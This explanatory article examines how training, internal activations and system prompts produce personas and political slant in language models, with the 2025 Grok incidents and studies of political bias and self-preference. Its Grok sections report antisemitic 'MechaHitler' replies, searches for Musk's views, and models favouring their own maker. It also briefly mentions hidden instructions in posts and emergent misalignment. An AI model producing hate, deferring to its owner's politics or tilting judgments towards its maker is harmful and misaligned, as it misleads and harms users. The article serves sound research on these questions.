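# What causes personas and political slant in language models

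## Three kinds of cause: training, internal representations and instructions

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Frequent users tend to talk about these models as if they had characters, saying that one leans left or that another defends its home country's government. Researchers call the character a model speaks as its persona, meaning a stable pattern of traits across many answers. A model has a political slant if its answers consistently favour one political side, party or country.

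A language model's slant can have several sources. The developer may have trained it in, deliberately or by accident. Some state inside the network may carry it while the model is writing. A few lines of instructions that the user never sees may bring it out. Sometimes the slant is mostly a product of the questionnaire used to measure it. Researchers can test each possibility, but each needs a different experiment, and it is easy to mistake the result of one for the result of another.

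### From base model to chat model

Developers make a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a network processes a huge body of text, and its weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it computes) are adjusted until it predicts the next token well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, explains that the resulting base model continues the user's text instead of answering it. Given the prompt "Which is the best country in the world?", a base model may well add four more quiz questions, since questions on the web often appear in lists. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, notes that base models reproduce the patterns of their training data indiscriminately. A base model can continue a party manifesto or a furious letter attacking that manifesto, so it has tendencies but hardly a single persona.

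Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards, and it turns this predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to favour the kind that people, or another model standing in for them, rated higher. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, for instance when its code passes automated tests. The result is the chat model, which developers often release as the "instruct" version.

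Outsiders see little of how most commercial models are trained. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's whole training process, and the team released the data and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Base training of the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine more. Base training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and finally long documents. The team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the second stage. So a modern "base" model can already have been trained on instructions, and a slant in one need not come from the web at large.

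A finished chat model receives more than the words the user types. A chat template, which is a fixed pattern of marker tokens, separates the turns of the conversation. A system prompt usually comes before the user's words and gives the model instructions from the developer or deploying company on how to behave. Editing this prompt takes a minute and doesn't change the model's weights.

A chat model with no system prompt still has a default persona, typically a helpful assistant, and instructions don't entirely remove it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small chat model, Qwen3-4B, to accept harmful requests. Without a system prompt, fine-tuning raised the acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. A system prompt demanding refusal lowered the fine-tuned model's rate to 26.2%, while one demanding compliance raised the original model's rate to 76.1%. Instructions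 changed both models' behavior substantially but did not fully override their training.

### Activations, directions and features

A network of this kind has several dozen layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token in the text. Llama 3.1 8B, one of four chat models studied in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that a mechanism called attention lets the activation at one position draw on those at earlier positions but not later ones, and that the next token is computed from the last position's activation after the final layer. A system prompt can therefore affect an answer only through activations.

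One can treat an activation as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector along which some property varies, such as formality or partisanship. The common recipe for finding one is subtraction. A researcher collects N pairs of examples, one member of each pair showing the trait and the other lacking it, records the activations h⁺ and h⁻ at a chosen layer, and averages the differences:

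v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

If the two sets of examples match on features such as topic, grammar and length, much of the effect of those features cancels out, and what remains roughly represents the trait. For character traits, researchers call the result a persona vector.

This presupposes that the researcher already knows what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for the opposite situation. It is a small second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a large stock of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

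h ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢ + b

Here h is the activation, each dᵢ is a learned direction, zᵢ is how strongly that direction is active on this token (zero for nearly all directions), and b is a constant offset. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the method in the same form, with an encoder that computes the strengths z from the activation and a decoder matrix whose columns are the directions. Researchers call each direction a feature and try to name it by looking at the texts on which it is most active. A feature might be named "French text" or "mentions of dogs".

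The stock of features has to be large because networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a space holds only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. When features outnumber dimensions, some must therefore overlap, and measuring along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it. The names researchers give to features also deserve some caution. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that many different sparse decompositions can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so a low reconstruction error does not show that the autoencoder has found the network's own concepts.

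The simplest tool is the probe, a classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. A probe is usually linear, which means it multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the products, and classifies the property as present if the sum is above a threshold. If the probe does well on texts it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the property.

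### An invented model that praises Ruritania

Suppose a chat model habitually praises Ruritania. When asked which country has done most for science, it names Ruritania, and when asked for a soup recipe, it adds that Ruritanians are exceptionally good at making soup. Three groups investigate why the model does this.

The first group obtains the post-training data and finds 3,000 example answers in which the assistant admires Ruritania. When it repeats the post-training from the same base model without those examples, the new model doesn't have the habit. A second group, without looking at the data, finds a direction in the middle layers that separates admiring sentences about Ruritania from neutral ones. Removing that direction while the model writes also stops the habit. A journalist obtains the system prompt and finds that deleting the line "Our readers are proud Ruritanians" stops it too.

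The three explanations are compatible because they describe parts of the same causal chain. Training can influence an answer months later only by changing the weights, which determine the activations. In this case, the 3,000 examples strengthened a direction and tied it to a certain sort of audience. The line in the system prompt also works through activations. Its tokens produce activations that later tokens draw on, and the text moves along the direction that training strengthened. Breaking the chain at any point stops the praise. Since removing either the training or the prompt line removes all of the praise, it makes no sense to ask what percentage is due to each.

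There are therefore three separate questions: which training produced the trait, which internal state carries it now, and which instruction brings it out. The answers can vary independently. If the praise had continued after the line was deleted, the group with the training data would still have been right, and the journalist would have learned that the trait belongs to the default persona.

Real networks show both links of this chain. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran the same response through a model with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference is the prompt's effect, expressed as a quantity added to the activations. When they prompted Llama-3.2-3B to flatter the user, this quantity was large at some tokens and close to zero at others.

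For training, Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, used the cache in which a model keeps its internal states for earlier tokens. They fine-tuned chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on twelve narrow tasks, then let the original model write while it drew on the fine-tuned model's cache. Habits such as always replying in German mostly came across. Skills such as extracting records into a data format did not. Much of the transferable effect sat at a few positions in the system prompt and the chat template, whose tokens were identical in every training example. The words there had not changed at all, yet fine-tuning had changed the states that the model computed from them. (With full fine-tuning, or a higher learning rate, the models relied less on the cache, so this is not the only way training leaves its mark.)

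Training can also tie a trait to the system prompt used during training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins, under fifteen different system prompts. Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread to most other prompts, while behaviour learned under more eccentric personas could stay confined to the prompt it was learned under. The further a prompt moved the model's activations from their default before fine-tuning, the more the behaviour tended to stay confined to that prompt (the correlation was 0.72 on average in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B). A Ruritanian habit learned under one company's prompt might therefore never show up in a test that uses another company's prompt.

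### Changing one thing

To establish a cause, a researcher has to change one thing, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the trait changes. This is easy for an instruction: the researcher asks the same model the same questions with and without that line in the prompt, repeating the test many times because models pick their words partly at random. For an internal state, the researcher keeps the weights and the prompt fixed and changes only the activation.

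Changing one part of training while holding the rest fixed is expensive, and cheaper comparisons give weaker evidence. A base model and its chat version differ in every ingredient of post-training, so comparing them can show that post-training as a whole made the difference, but not whether the example answers or the preference data did. Checkpoints after each stage, such as Olmo 3's, can narrow the cause down to a stage. Models from two different companies differ in practically everything. Laubrock ran a stricter test in an experiment on whether models can tell human from AI-written German texts. He fine-tuned on otherwise identical data with and without 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. The added examples improved the model's answers about newspaper and textbook passages, but reversed its answers about chat messages, so that it tended to mistake human messages for AI-written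 ones. This side effect can be attributed to the 2,000 examples only because the rest was held fixed.

A probe alone cannot establish a cause, because it reads the model's activations without changing them. Suppose a probe detects "praise of Ruritania" with 98% accuracy. The activations may contain that information because the model is about to use it, or equally because the question mentioned Ruritania and such questions tend to get praise in reply. Joshi and colleagues class this as evidence of association, which is compatible with too many explanations to identify the cause. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes the related point that activations may contain a readable signal with no causal connection to the outputs.

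A probe can find information in a model that the model does not use in its answers. Laubrock tested six base models and their post-trained versions on true and false statements, some containing a negation. Probes recovered the truth of the negated statements almost perfectly in every model, yet several of the base models answered badly because their answers did not draw on this information until after post-training. Claims that go further than the evidence supports seem to be common. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers about the insides of models and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method behind them allowed.

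### Steering and ablation

Two interventions turn a direction from something readable into something one can test. Steering adds it to the activation while the model writes:

h' = h + αv

where v is the direction and α sets the strength; a negative α pushes the other way. Ablation takes the direction out:

h' = h − ((h − μ)·d)d

Here d is the direction scaled to length one and μ is the average activation over some reference set of texts. The product (h − μ)·d measures how far the activation lies from the average along d, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. In a toy space of two dimensions, take h = (3, 4), μ = (1, 0) and d = (1, 0). The product is 2, and the result is (1, 4): the first number has gone back to its average and the other is untouched. A good deal hangs on the reference texts. If the model was already praising Ruritania in all of them, the average contains the praise,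 and returning to the average will not remove it. (Researchers use "ablation" more widely too, for removing any single component, including one line of a system prompt.)

Steering adds a direction to test whether it is sufficient to produce a trait, and ablation removes the direction to test whether it is necessary. A component can pass one test and fail the other. If a house has two heaters and either can keep it warm, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. Loos and Eberle ran both tests on the same behaviours by copying caches between the original and fine-tuned models in both directions. For replying in German, the fine-tuned model's cache was enough to produce the behaviour in the original model, and the fine-tuned model mostly lost the behaviour without it. For step-by-step reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B, the fine-tuned model's cache was again enough, but the fine-tuned model kept reasoning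 step by step when given the original model's cache.

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, applied both formulas to the direction that separates Chinese from English inside Qwen 3.5-2B. Adding the direction at layer 18 on prompts that normally got English replies produced text that was 99.4% Chinese characters. For ablation, he used prompts that normally got Chinese replies, with 89% Chinese characters. Removing the direction in the early and middle layers changed little, perhaps because later layers could recover the language from other information. Removing it at the end of the network cut the share to 17.6%. He interprets even this large drop as the model falling back on English, not as proof that the direction is strictly necessary. Joshi and colleagues recommend similar caution about steering, which identifies a "control handle" but does not by itself show that the model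 normally uses that handle.

A failed intervention also needs careful interpretation. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode the steering vectors. If the Ruritanian direction has no effect under a system prompt that demands neutrality, the prompt may be overriding it.

### The standard controls

Any large enough change to a network's activations will alter its output, so the first control is a push of equal size in a random direction. In Srivastav's experiment, the random push produced 2.7% Chinese characters, compared with 99.4% for the language direction, so the size of the push alone doesn't explain the effect.

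Outperforming random directions is still a fairly low bar. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the direction of interest. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured this. A tougher comparison rebuilds the direction from the same pairs of examples after swapping the "with" and "without" labels in a random half or so of them. For a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, none of 320 random directions matched the real one's effect, but four of 320 label-swapped directions beat it. All four pointed in much the same direction as the original, so they hardly count as independent alternatives. Raj used both kinds of control at 109 settings across four models and found average effects near zero for each. The two findings are compatible because label-swapped directions lean towards the real one about as often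 as away from it, which an average doesn't show, so it is better to look at the whole spread of effects.

Researchers also score coherence, because a model that just repeated "Ruritania, glorious Ruritania" would score highly on a count of favourable mentions. A judge, often another language model, rates whether the text still makes sense. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a comparison of prompting, steering and fine-tuning on 50 behaviours, scored relevance to the question as well. Srivastav gives an example of why such checks are needed. Under strong steering, Qwen 3.5-2B reasoned in Chinese on all 200 of a set of science questions and gave a valid final answer to none of them.

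Testing the steered model on unrelated prompts reveals subtler damage. If a model steered to praise Ruritania also praises Belgium and the user's spelling, the direction is for praise in general. Raj chose steering strengths meant to lower scores by at most three percentage points on any of three standard benchmarks, then tested them on tasks that had not been used to make the choice. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by about ten points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions.

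A direction that steers one model can't be assumed to work in another until someone tests it there. Raj found that steering worked best around 35 to 52% of the way through the layers in three of his models, but at 63 to 70% in Qwen2.5. Luo and colleagues, using human raters, found that steering led to more factual correction in free text from a DeepSeek model but could not establish the same for Qwen.

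An effect that survives all of this may still appear only in the kind of test that revealed it. Many steering studies use a forced-choice test, in which the model must pick one option and cannot set out both sides. Raj retested some of his effects in open-ended writing, scored from 0 to 4. Sycophancy rose when he steered towards it and fell when he steered away. For hallucination, the unsteered models scored 1.86, and steering in either direction raised the score to about 2.08.

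## Grok in 2025: changed instructions and changed politics

Instructions are the easiest of these causes to change. In 2025, xAI repeatedly and publicly changed the instructions for its chatbot, Grok. Elon Musk owns both xAI and the social network X, where anyone can tag Grok in a post and get a short public reply. Musk wanted an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning, and he complained more than once that Grok's replies were too "woke".

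### February to July 2025

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes four incidents, the earliest from February. Users who asked Grok to show its reasoning about who spreads the most misinformation on X found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said that an employee had added the instruction thinking it would help, and that the company had since removed it.

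In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. One user wanted to check a pitcher's reported pay and got a paragraph on farm killings that never mentioned baseball. There is no evidence that South Africa has organised killings of white farmers. On 15 May xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This case is unusually simple evidence about causes because the new instruction concerned a specific topic, which Grok then brought up in unrelated replies.

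Because the instructions were published, outsiders could follow the next change. On 6 July, xAI added two instructions, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) dates the change to 7 July. The May version had only warned Grok against automatically deferring to mainstream authority and media. Users soon complained that Grok had tilted to the right. It told one of them that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

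Grok's replies became much worse after a second change, at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July. xAI said an update to code outside the model had added old, discarded instructions to Grok's input, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The instructions stayed live for 16 hours. On 8 July, a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg called children who had died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok remarked on the surname with "every damn time", an antisemitic catchphrase. When asked which historical figure could best deal with such "anti-white hate", it named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", apparently after a user had offered that name as one of two choices, and wrote rape fantasies about a Minnesota politician. xAI switched off replies from Grok's account that afternoon.

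### xAI's test of the added lines

xAI explained itself on 12 July. *groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces the full statement, lists eleven added instructions, and most of them look harmless: answer in the language of the post, give no links, don't promise users anything. To find the culprits, xAI removed parts of the prompt in what it called "multiple ablations and experiments", and it held three lines responsible. The first was to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend politically correct people. The second was to understand the tone, context and language of the post and reflect them in the reply. The third was to reply "just like a human", keep it engaging and not repeat what the post had already said.

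Only the first of these instructions is political. The other two call for imitation and liveliness, and imitating a thread full of hate produces more hate. xAI similarly said that the instructions led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce whatever leanings the thread already contained. If so, the antisemitism came from the posts Grok was answering and from what it had learned in training about how such conversations continue, not from the prompt. This would also explain why Grok did not express Nazi views in every conversation. In his 9 July blog post *No, Grok, No*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Grok was still linking deaths to Trump's cuts to the National Weather Service.

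The test is decent evidence. xAI also deleted the added instructions and simulated the threads that had triggered the bad replies, to confirm that the problem was gone. But the company did not publish any numbers, such as how often the bad replies appeared with all eleven lines in place or after each deletion. It is also unclear whether xAI had to remove all three lines or just one. If any of the three could produce the behaviour alone, deleting just one would have changed nothing, and a careless tester would have wrongly concluded that the deleted line had no effect.

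xAI wrote that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model". As a statement about what changed on the night of 7 July, that may well be right. As a statement about everything that contributed, it claims too much, since xAI tested the lines on its own model and the same lines might do very little to another.

### Doubts about xAI's account

Mowshowitz had raised this point before the full statement came out, when the line about politically incorrect claims was circulating as the explanation. He was very confident that adding that line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused similar behaviour. He thought fine-tuning was more likely the main cause, with prompt changes contributing. He suggested emergent misalignment as one possibility, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious much more widely.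 Part of his doubt was weakened on 12 July, when it emerged that the prompt had also contained instructions to mirror the tone of the thread. The rest still stands, because nobody has reported testing those instructions on the other three chatbots. The experts Cooper (2025) interviewed for *The American Prospect* were similarly undecided, but agreed that Musk was almost certainly having Grok fine-tuned, its prompt changed, or both.

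It is also unclear which model was running. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* relays a suggestion from Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, that xAI had quietly put its next model, Grok 4, on X before the official launch.

Walls's evidence was that Grok had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk, and that Grok 4 turned out to favor Musk's opinions to an unusual degree. If Walls is right, the model and the prompt both changed within a few days, so the timing of the incident doesn't show which change caused it, but his evidence is thin. Mowshowitz also warned that posts to Grok could contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot of a strange reply may leave out what caused it.

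On the day of xAI's statement, Musk posted that he had spent several hours on the system prompt without success, because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025). The remark was awkward for xAI but didn't flatly contradict it, because Musk wanted a Grok that was neither "woke" nor MechaHitler, which is harder than getting rid of the antisemitic posts. He evidently thought training mattered, and in June he had asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to train Grok on. Whether any of these had reached the model by July is unknown. xAI had published its prompts but very little about its training data or alignment methods, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* pointed out.

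The private version of Grok was the nearest thing to a control during the incident. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that users could still talk to it after xAI had frozen the public account. The reports that Mowshowitz had seen all described it as behaving normally, which favours the prompt as the explanation. But a private chat also lacks the thread of hostile posts, so the two versions differed in more than their instructions.

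### The New York Times analysis

*The New York Times* looked for less dramatic changes. Its reporters used Grok's API, the interface for programmers, to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the reporters recreated earlier versions of the bot by adding the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. WBUR (2025) reports that they examined thousands of answers, so a few chance replies are unlikely to have produced the pattern.

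According to a *Times* passage quoted by FlowingData, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, particularly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. With 41 questions, that means at least 21 answers moved right and roughly 14 moved left, so at most about six stayed the same.

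One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". In June Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" over a reply on the same subject, and under the prompt of 6 July it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. The heise online article *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts shifted the answers clearly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. On 8 July Grok said the number of genders was "potentially infinite". Three days later it insisted there were two, under new instructions not to trust the mainstream media blindly.

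The third of answers that moved left is the most informative part of the result, because a prompt that simply shifted the model along a left-right scale should have moved all the answers the same way. An instruction to distrust the media contains no position on abortion, so the model's position probably comes from training. Roon, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, similarly predicted that a model can be instructed to be right-wing, but that the result will be full of internal contradictions because a prompt can't easily override a worldview that training has built in.

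The *Times* also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version that xAI offers to businesses without the public bot's editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The weights alone therefore can't have produced the public bot's slant, because it would have remained without the instructions. The Decoder concludes that the slant was a deliberate editorial choice, which seems a fair explanation of the gap between the two versions.

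The control still leaves several questions open. "Neutral" here means close to ChatGPT and Gemini, whose answers also come from post-training. The comparison also can't show whether xAI's training had made Grok unusually responsive to such instructions. Testing that would require giving Gemini the same prompts and checking whether its answers shifted as far. Finally, the later model used to replay the May prompt may have had different weights from the May model. If xAI also retrained Grok between May and July, the replay would not capture that change, and X users would have seen a larger or smaller shift than the *Times* measured.

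### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Grok 4, which xAI launched on 9 July, tended to look up Musk's views when asked about the conflict between Israel and Palestine, although it had no known instruction to do so. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word which side it supported. Its displayed reasoning, reproduced in *Grok* (Willison, 2025), shows that it searched the web for Musk's stance and then X for his posts on the subject. It answered "Israel". The data scientist Jeremy Howard, who first documented this behaviour, found that 54 of the 64 citations for a question on the conflict concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

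Willison got Grok to repeat its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, and the system prompt included an instruction to use sources representing all parties when a question was controversial.

Grok did not do this consistently. When another user asked Willison's question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". In tests by the news agency AFP, Grok referred to Musk on some questions but not on most. The wording also seemed to matter. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ignored the one-word limit and wrote a long reply with a table of arguments for each side. This is only a hint that the word "you" was the trigger, because he reports a single run of each wording and the model's output is partly random.

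Willison guessed that the model "knew" it was Grok 4, built by xAI, and that Musk owned xAI, so when someone asked for its opinion it searched for his. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. The company wrote that when the model is asked what it thinks, it reasons that an AI has no opinions, but that as xAI's product it should find out what xAI or Musk has said and align itself with the company. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a line of displayed reasoning that fits this: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered." A model's written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of what determines its answer, but the searches did take place.

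xAI responded with a new line in the prompt, requiring answers to come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days before, a comment in the prompt had promised that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports. So the company itself apparently located part of the problem in the weights. Even if the new line worked perfectly, that would not show that the old prompt had caused the habit, because an instruction can suppress something that training put there.

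A more direct test would change only the line that introduces the model as "Grok 4 built by xAI". If the searches for Musk depend on that line, replacing xAI with another company should make the model stop searching for Musk or search for that company's owner instead.

### Telling a model which company made it

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, ran a closely related test on models from other companies. They came to it by accident. They had given GPT-4o a list of eight positive and eight negative words, such as "love" and "war", and asked it to write either "GPT" or "Gemini" after each. The score is the share of positive words paired with the model's own name and negative words paired with the rival's, so 0.5 means no preference. GPT-4o scored 0.984 on the public ChatGPT website but 0.527, or almost no preference, through the API.

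The researchers suspected the system prompt. The website's prompt is widely thought to begin by telling the model that it is ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI, while the API supplies no such line. Without it, GPT-4o readily agreed that it was Claude 2.0 when asked which version of Claude it was. So they added one sentence to the API prompt, either true ("You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI") or false, with the name and maker of a rival model. They ran each condition 240 times. The false sentence always named the rival in the comparison, so that GPT-4o was told it was Gemini when the choice was between OpenAI and Google. These are its scores:

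| Preference measured in GPT-4o | Told it is ChatGPT | Told it is the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT over Gemini | 0.943 | 0.002 |
| GPT over Claude | 0.912 | 0.004 |
| OpenAI over Google | 0.979 | 0.100 |
| OpenAI over Anthropic | 0.907 | 0.079 |
| Sam Altman over Sundar Pichai | 0.380 | 0.090 |
| Sam Altman over Dario Amodei | 0.802 | 0.665 |

GPT-4o's preference between companies reversed almost completely, even though the weights were the same in both columns and the added sentence contained no praise. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the same pattern less clearly, with its score for Google over OpenAI falling from 0.852 to 0.440 when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT. Preferences between the companies' chief executives, shown in the last two rows, moved much less, perhaps because the models had already learned a lot about these people. Gemini favoured Pichai over Altman about as strongly under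 either identity (0.963 and 0.949).

Several controls narrow down the explanation. A prompt reading "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the preference, so mentioning the name isn't enough. The effect also appeared with an invented model, Kingo, and its invented maker, Ramp AI, which the models can't have learned anything flattering about. When the researchers used pronouns in place of the models' names, both models strongly attached the good words to "me" even without a system prompt. Training had evidently taught them to associate "me" with "good", and the added sentence determined which company benefited.

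Lehr and colleagues also argue that the models are not just playing a role, because an instruction to be neutral and unbiased reduced GPT-4o's preference only slightly and Gemini's not at all. This argument is less convincing, because instructions often override a trained tendency only in part, so a model playing ChatGPT could fail to be neutral for the same reason as one with a deeper bias. The word task also produces very large effects because it forces a choice between two names. The effects were much smaller on more realistic questions. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated a job candidate who praised GPT and disparaged Gemini at 5.17 out of 7, and one with the opposite views at 4.98. When told it was Gemini, it rated them at 5.05 and 5.12. Across such ratings of candidates, security software and medical chatbots, the models significantly favoured the side matching their assigned identity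 in 20 of 24 comparisons.

This makes the first half of xAI's explanation for Grok 4 plausible, since one line about who made a model can tilt its judgments towards that company. The experiment did not test the second half, in which the model looks up its owner's politics. The shifts for chief executives were small, which is a reason not to assume that the second half follows from the first.

### What a changed prompt proves

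If a new instruction changes a model's answers while the weights stay fixed, the instruction was sufficient to cause the change in that model, on that type of input. The *Times* replay and the assigned-identity experiment both support this kind of conclusion. The events of 8 July support it a little less firmly, because xAI published no figures and may also have changed the model.

None of this measures what training contributed, because a clean test of a prompt keeps the training fixed. "Reflect the tone of the post" produces Nazi replies only in a model that has learned how Nazis write and will write that way when asked. "You are ChatGPT" favours OpenAI only in a model that already rates itself highly. To find out how much depends on the model, one has to give different models the same instruction, as researchers later did when they tested seven models with the same ideological prompts.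 Likewise, Grok 4.3's 2026 score for political balance can't be inferred from how earlier versions behaved, even under an identical prompt.

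## Tests of political balance: the Washington Post study and the developers' own

*The New York Times* could see Grok's answers change because it asked the bot the same 41 questions under different prompts. Most tests of political slant involve the harder task of trying to determine where a model stands as it is, so the results depend partly on the questions, the answers the model is allowed to give and who scores them.

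Researchers began testing ChatGPT in this way within weeks of its launch in late 2022. By January 2023 a team from the Technical University of Munich and the University of Hamburg had concluded that it had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation", according to Brookings' *The politics of AI*. Motoki (2023) found a tilt towards the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and the Labour Party in Britain. The study compared ChatGPT's ordinary answers with those it gave while impersonating a party's supporters. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) cites the resulting correlations as 0.957 with the Democratic answers and −0.118 with the conservative ones.

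The study quickly drew objections. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* reported that when Colin Fraser reversed the order in which the prompt asked about the average Democrat and the average Republican, ChatGPT's supposed opinions agreed with the Republicans most of the time. The study had also put all its questions into one prompt, and after a while the model seemed to stop following the task and give every question the same answer.

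### Forced choices and the Political Compass

Many of these studies used the Political Compass, an internet quiz with 62 propositions and four possible answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The site turns the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one for economic left to right and the other for libertarian to authoritarian.

The site keeps its scoring formula secret, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a model to the resulting coordinates. Eighteen propositions count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score and one towards neither. Under this formula, a model that ignores the propositions and always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis. That score looks markedly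 authoritarian, but it comes entirely from the order of the options. A model that picks at random scores at the centre on average, so it looks moderate.

Debevc and colleagues then gave the quiz to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They used 300 combinations of settings for each model and version, varying the language, the wording of the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options. Most of the models still leaned left and libertarian on average, but their coordinates shifted considerably with the instructions, language and format, and with whether a model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. A score from one run with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how far a model leans.

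Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tried to build a better instrument. They added political items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, and had 11 models respond to 89 statements. Each statement came in three versions, one of which reversed its politics, and with ten different lead-ins. Three runs of everything gave 88,110 responses, most of them free text that a classifier then sorted into agreement, disagreement or neither. For the statements on each side, they subtracted the share of disagreement from the share of agreement, and combined the two sides like this:

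bias = (bias towards right-wing statements − bias towards left-wing statements) / 2

The score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with every statement has a bias of 1 towards each side, and the two cancel to give a score of zero. On the Political Compass, agreeing with everything can push a model towards an edge. Faulborn and colleagues found that the Political Compass exaggerated the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5, and that scores often shifted with the prompt. The chat models still leaned further left than the base models.

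That comparison is almost the only one in this literature that points to a stage of training, post-training as a whole. However, some of the apparent shift between base and chat models may only reflect chat models learning to answer the question. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado gave each model three political quizzes ten times and analysed its free text in three ways: whether its vocabulary resembled that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, which way its policy recommendations leaned, and how warmly it wrote about 290 public figures. Chat models came out left of centre on all four methods. Base models came out near the centre on the quizzes but slightly left on the other three. Rozado suspects that base models often answer quizzes incoherently, which would matter because, as Debevc and colleagues' calculation shows, incoherent answers move the score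 towards the centre whatever the model's slant.

Despite these problems, the leftward direction of the lean in early chat models seems fairly secure, though its size is much less certain. Rozado's free-text methods, which don't force a choice, point the same way as the quizzes. Alali and colleagues also found a good deal of stability when they used five ways of prompting to ask nine models about 24 disputes, most of them outside American politics. The stance never changed in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, though models varied a lot. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues and Mistral-7B on 19.

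### The Washington Post study

In mid-2026 *The Washington Post* tried a format closer to ordinary use. Its reporter Kevin Schaul put political questions designed by researchers to six current models, which answered in their own words but in no more than 30 of them. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the results:

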